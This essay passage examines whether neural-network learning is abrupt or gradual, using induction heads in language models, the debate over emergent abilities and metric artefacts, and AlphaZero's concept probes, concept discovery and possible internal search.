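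A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. Once a text has mentioned Vladimir Kramnik, for example, an induction head makes "Kramnik" more likely after the next "Vladimir". It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came before.

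Olsson and colleagues tracked how well a model uses earlier text by measuring how much better it predicts the 500th token than the 50th. The advantage was below 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error, until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4 nats, meaning the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The advantage then stayed at that level for the rest of training. In the same window between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, induction heads formed, the training error fell in a visible bump, and the model's predictions began to change in a different direction. No scheduled change in the learning rate could have caused these shifts.

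In the large models, this window took up 1–2% of training. AlphaZero's adoption of 1. e4 took 1%, and the change in Black's replies took 3.5%, so the durations are comparable. The comparison also shows how loosely researchers use the term. Going from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, as is going from 16k to 32k steps in AlphaZero, and a model passes through many intermediate states on the way.

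Olsson and colleagues know much more about the cause of the shift they studied than anyone knows about AlphaZero's. When they changed the transformer's design so that induction heads could form more easily, the improvement came earlier, and it also appeared in one-layer models, which normally never show it. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads took away almost all of the ability to learn from the text. Nobody has identified a component of AlphaZero whose formation causes the new openings, or changed when they appear by making such a component easier to form. AlphaZero's training data also changes as the program improves, which could produce a rapid change without any comparable event inside the network.

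Olsson and colleagues are cautious about their large models because they had only 15 points in time, which makes it less surprising that two changes coincide. The same caution applies to AlphaZero. If the probes covered ten intervals and two unrelated changes were equally likely to fall in any of them, both changes would fall in the same interval one time in ten. The evidence from AlphaZero's probes, value regression and openings roughly agrees, which makes pure coincidence unlikely, although a single change in the shared blocks could still explain all three.

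*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) relies on this kind of agreement. It reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary variety, shift together during training, and concludes that the model really does reorganise. Such agreement makes it less likely that one badly chosen measure produced the effect. For AlphaZero, it supports the claim that the changes clustered in time, but it is weaker evidence that they were abrupt, since three gradual increases can coincide as easily as three sudden ones.

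### Jumps that come from the measure

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many abilities seem to appear suddenly only because of how researchers score them. For example, a model might get credit for a five-token answer only if every token is right. If its accuracy on each token rises steadily from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, its score on the task goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. The score rises faster and faster, although the model has not changed suddenly. The paper is about models of increasing size, but the same arithmetic applies to one model at successive points in training.

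*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputed how far this goes. It looked at checkpoints from training and replaced the all-or-nothing scoring of two multiple-choice tests with continuous measures, such as the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the overall training error had fallen below a certain level. This study is closer to AlphaZero's case because it follows models through training. However, it locates the start of improvement by training error rather than time, so it shows that improvement began late but not that it was quick.

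*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as a jump. In its example, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The statistic is the total gain of 85 points divided by the median step of 10, or 8.5, which is below the threshold for a jump even though the last step looks like one. The statistic also depends on how the checkpoints are spaced, and no formula of this type can make up for missing checkpoints. For the smooth curve in the earlier table, the statistic is about 4 if the checkpoints are 4,000 steps apart from 16k to 32k, and about 56 if they are at 8k, 16k, 32k and 64k.

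AlphaZero's probe scores for numerical concepts escape the simplest version of the objection, because r² gives partial credit. But the penalty on the probe's weights brings in a threshold of its own. For a probe that uses a single activation, whose correlation with the concept is ρ, the result works out as

r² = ρ² − k² if ρ is greater than k, and 0 otherwise

Here k grows with the penalty and shrinks as the activation gets larger. The table shows what happens if k is 0.3 and the correlation rises steadily.

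| Correlation ρ | r² without a penalty | r² with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

A concept that the network had been building from the start would seem to appear halfway through training. With the penalties the team used, the threshold for a single strong activation is probably far below 0.3, so the delay would be negligible. The delay could be substantial when many weak activations each carry a little of the concept, because each has to pass the threshold separately.

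The value regression, which has no penalty on its weights, gives small weights to king safety, threats and mobility well before 32,000 steps. These weights suggest that AlphaZero's evaluation did not ignore the three concepts until a sudden event at that point. The smooth curve in the earlier table is also small but nonzero early in training. Its value at 16,000 steps is 0.01, which would look flat on a chart but could be distinguished from zero with a large enough sample.

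For yes/no concepts such as mate threats, the probe's answer for each position is either right or wrong, so a slight improvement in the probe can change many answers from wrong to right at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes how such cut-offs make smooth progress look abrupt. According to the book, a claim of sudden learning is stronger if it survives a change of metric, a different subset of the data and a check of the mechanism. The first two checks would be easy to run on AlphaZero. The team could refit the probes with a much weaker penalty, and could score positions with and without queens separately. If the rise at 32k were just as steep in every version, the choice of measure would be unlikely to explain it.

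### Smooth curves that hide jumps

Abrupt learning can also look gradual, because an average over many small jumps looks smooth. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) describes a system called CoNet that improves slowly over a long stage. When the researchers plotted individual problems, accuracy rose sharply on each one the system learned during this stage. The variance of the results peaked at the same moment, and the researchers take the two together as the mark of a phase transition.

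The peak in variance may be weaker evidence of abrupt learning than it seems. If the variance is that of right and wrong answers, it equals p(1 − p) for a success rate p, which is always largest when p passes 50%, even if p rises slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues also distrust measures like accuracy on a single problem. Still, a smooth probe score could hide sudden learning in AlphaZero. Each score summarises 30,000 test positions, and king safety combines pawn shelter, nearby attackers and several other features. The network might have learned to recognise each feature quite suddenly, at different times, and r² would still have climbed smoothly. Tracking the probe's error on individual positions from checkpoint to checkpoint would show whether it fell in steps.

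AlphaZero's learning probably wasn't grokking, in which a network first memorises a fixed set of examples and only much later finds a rule that works for new ones. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) distinguishes grokking from abrupt learning in networks that constantly receive fresh examples and so have no fixed set to memorise. AlphaZero is closer to the second case, because its buffer turns over so quickly that, at the pace of the 2017 run, it trains on each position only about twice on average.

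The existing explanations of such plateaus are hard to transfer to AlphaZero. One is that training passes close to a series of nearly flat regions, where the error hardly changes in any direction, and speeds up whenever it leaves one. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* points out that, for transformers, these results assume extremely small starting parameters and a simplified form of attention. Another line of work estimates the local learning coefficient, which describes how freely the current parameters can change without making the error worse. Shifts in this coefficient mark stages of training. Estimating it requires no list of human concepts, so the AlphaZero team could use it to check whether 32,000 steps is a turning point for the whole network or only for the concepts that Stockfish scores. Because the training data changes, they would have to calculate the error on a fixed set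 of positions.

### Learning after the plateau

Stockfish's total score leveled off at 128,000 steps, but AlphaZero kept learning, for instance by refining its openings for hundreds of thousands of steps. Olsson and colleagues similarly point out that a language model's score can stay constant while the mechanism behind it keeps changing.

Clearer evidence comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, who used the program's training history to look for chess ideas that people don't have. They took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, which corresponds to a score of about 61% for the stronger one, and collected positions in which the two preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search chose with others that it rejected. They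 then looked for the sparsest set of weights v for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every move, where z⁺ is the network's activations along the chosen line and z⁻ its activations along a rejected one. Each v is a candidate concept: something that AlphaZero's plan increases and the alternatives don't.

Most candidates were useless, so the team tested whether an earlier checkpoint could learn them. The student was the latest checkpoint whose top move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. The learning test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

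In the reported results, the student was the checkpoint from 16,000 training iterations. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it chose the final network's move in new positions as often as a checkpoint that had gone through 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. The upper end of this range is well past the point where the human concepts level off, so for some ideas AlphaZero's choice of move was still changing long after the probes for Stockfish's total score had stopped improving.

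These results don't show how much of AlphaZero's learning came this late. Schut and colleagues chose positions where two strong versions disagree, so they were bound to find late changes. Agreement with the final network can also increase because the preference between equally good moves changed, as with the two replies to the Ruy Lopez. The 75-point difference shows that the later version was stronger overall, but not that each new preference contributed.

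Some ideas learned late in training take precedence over ones learned early. In one example, White provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6 and later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, 9 points for 6. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and the sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not there. A network that had learned only to count material would rate the sacrifice as a mistake.

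Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried a set of puzzles based on such concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried a new set. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles in the first set and 24 of 51 in the second. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and did worse on two. All four saw the solutions, so there was no comparison group, and the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the result a proof of concept.

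### Could a search inside the network grow from useful parts?

Whether learning is stepwise or abrupt matters for the larger question of how a network could come to carry out a search of its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats sudden transitions as a safety problem because they make a model's future abilities hard to forecast. If a search developed slowly from simpler parts, researchers would have some warning.

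Such a search would need at least parts that find possible moves, represent the positions they lead to, and compare the results. Training strengthens only what reduces the current error, so a part is unlikely to develop unless it helps as soon as it appears. Detecting threats helps immediately, since a network that represents which pieces are under attack can evaluate a position better. A search could later use the same information to pick out captures worth considering. In AlphaZero, threats become easier to decode in the early blocks at about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through the run, which is consistent with the start of gradual assembly.

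But a network can mark every attacked piece on the board without searching ahead, or even representing the position after a single capture. It can also represent material, mobility and king safety without looking ahead, because they describe the current position. Even mate threats may be recognized from familiar patterns. The AlphaZero timeline therefore shows when the network learned some possible components of search, but not when, or whether, it combined them.

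A capability may also appear suddenly even if its parts are useful earlier. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) follows small transformers as they learn a task that depends on induction heads. Early in training, the first-layer heads helped the model's output directly. By the end, cutting that direct route lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, because the output now depended on the second-layer heads. The error still dropped suddenly when the full circuit formed, even though the first layer had helped before then.

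AlphaZero's training may make look-ahead more likely to develop gradually. It trains the network to match the results of an 800-simulation search, so learning to anticipate one more move in just a few types of position slightly reduces the network's error. On the other hand, look-ahead may depend on one shared mechanism that carries information from a future move back to the present choice, like the attention head that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela. Until that mechanism works, better threat detection might not produce any look-ahead.

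Researchers could test whether search developed gradually or abruptly by repeating the Leela experiments on copies of a network saved at short intervals during training. In each copy, they would probe for attacked squares, then swap the activations on the landing square of the third move and measure how much this disturbs the network's choice of first move. If search develops gradually, the effect of the swap should increase slowly, perhaps in one type of puzzle after another, following the rise in probe accuracy. If the effect appears in every type of puzzle within a few thousand steps, long after the network has learned to detect attacks, then the last stage of learning to search was abrupt.
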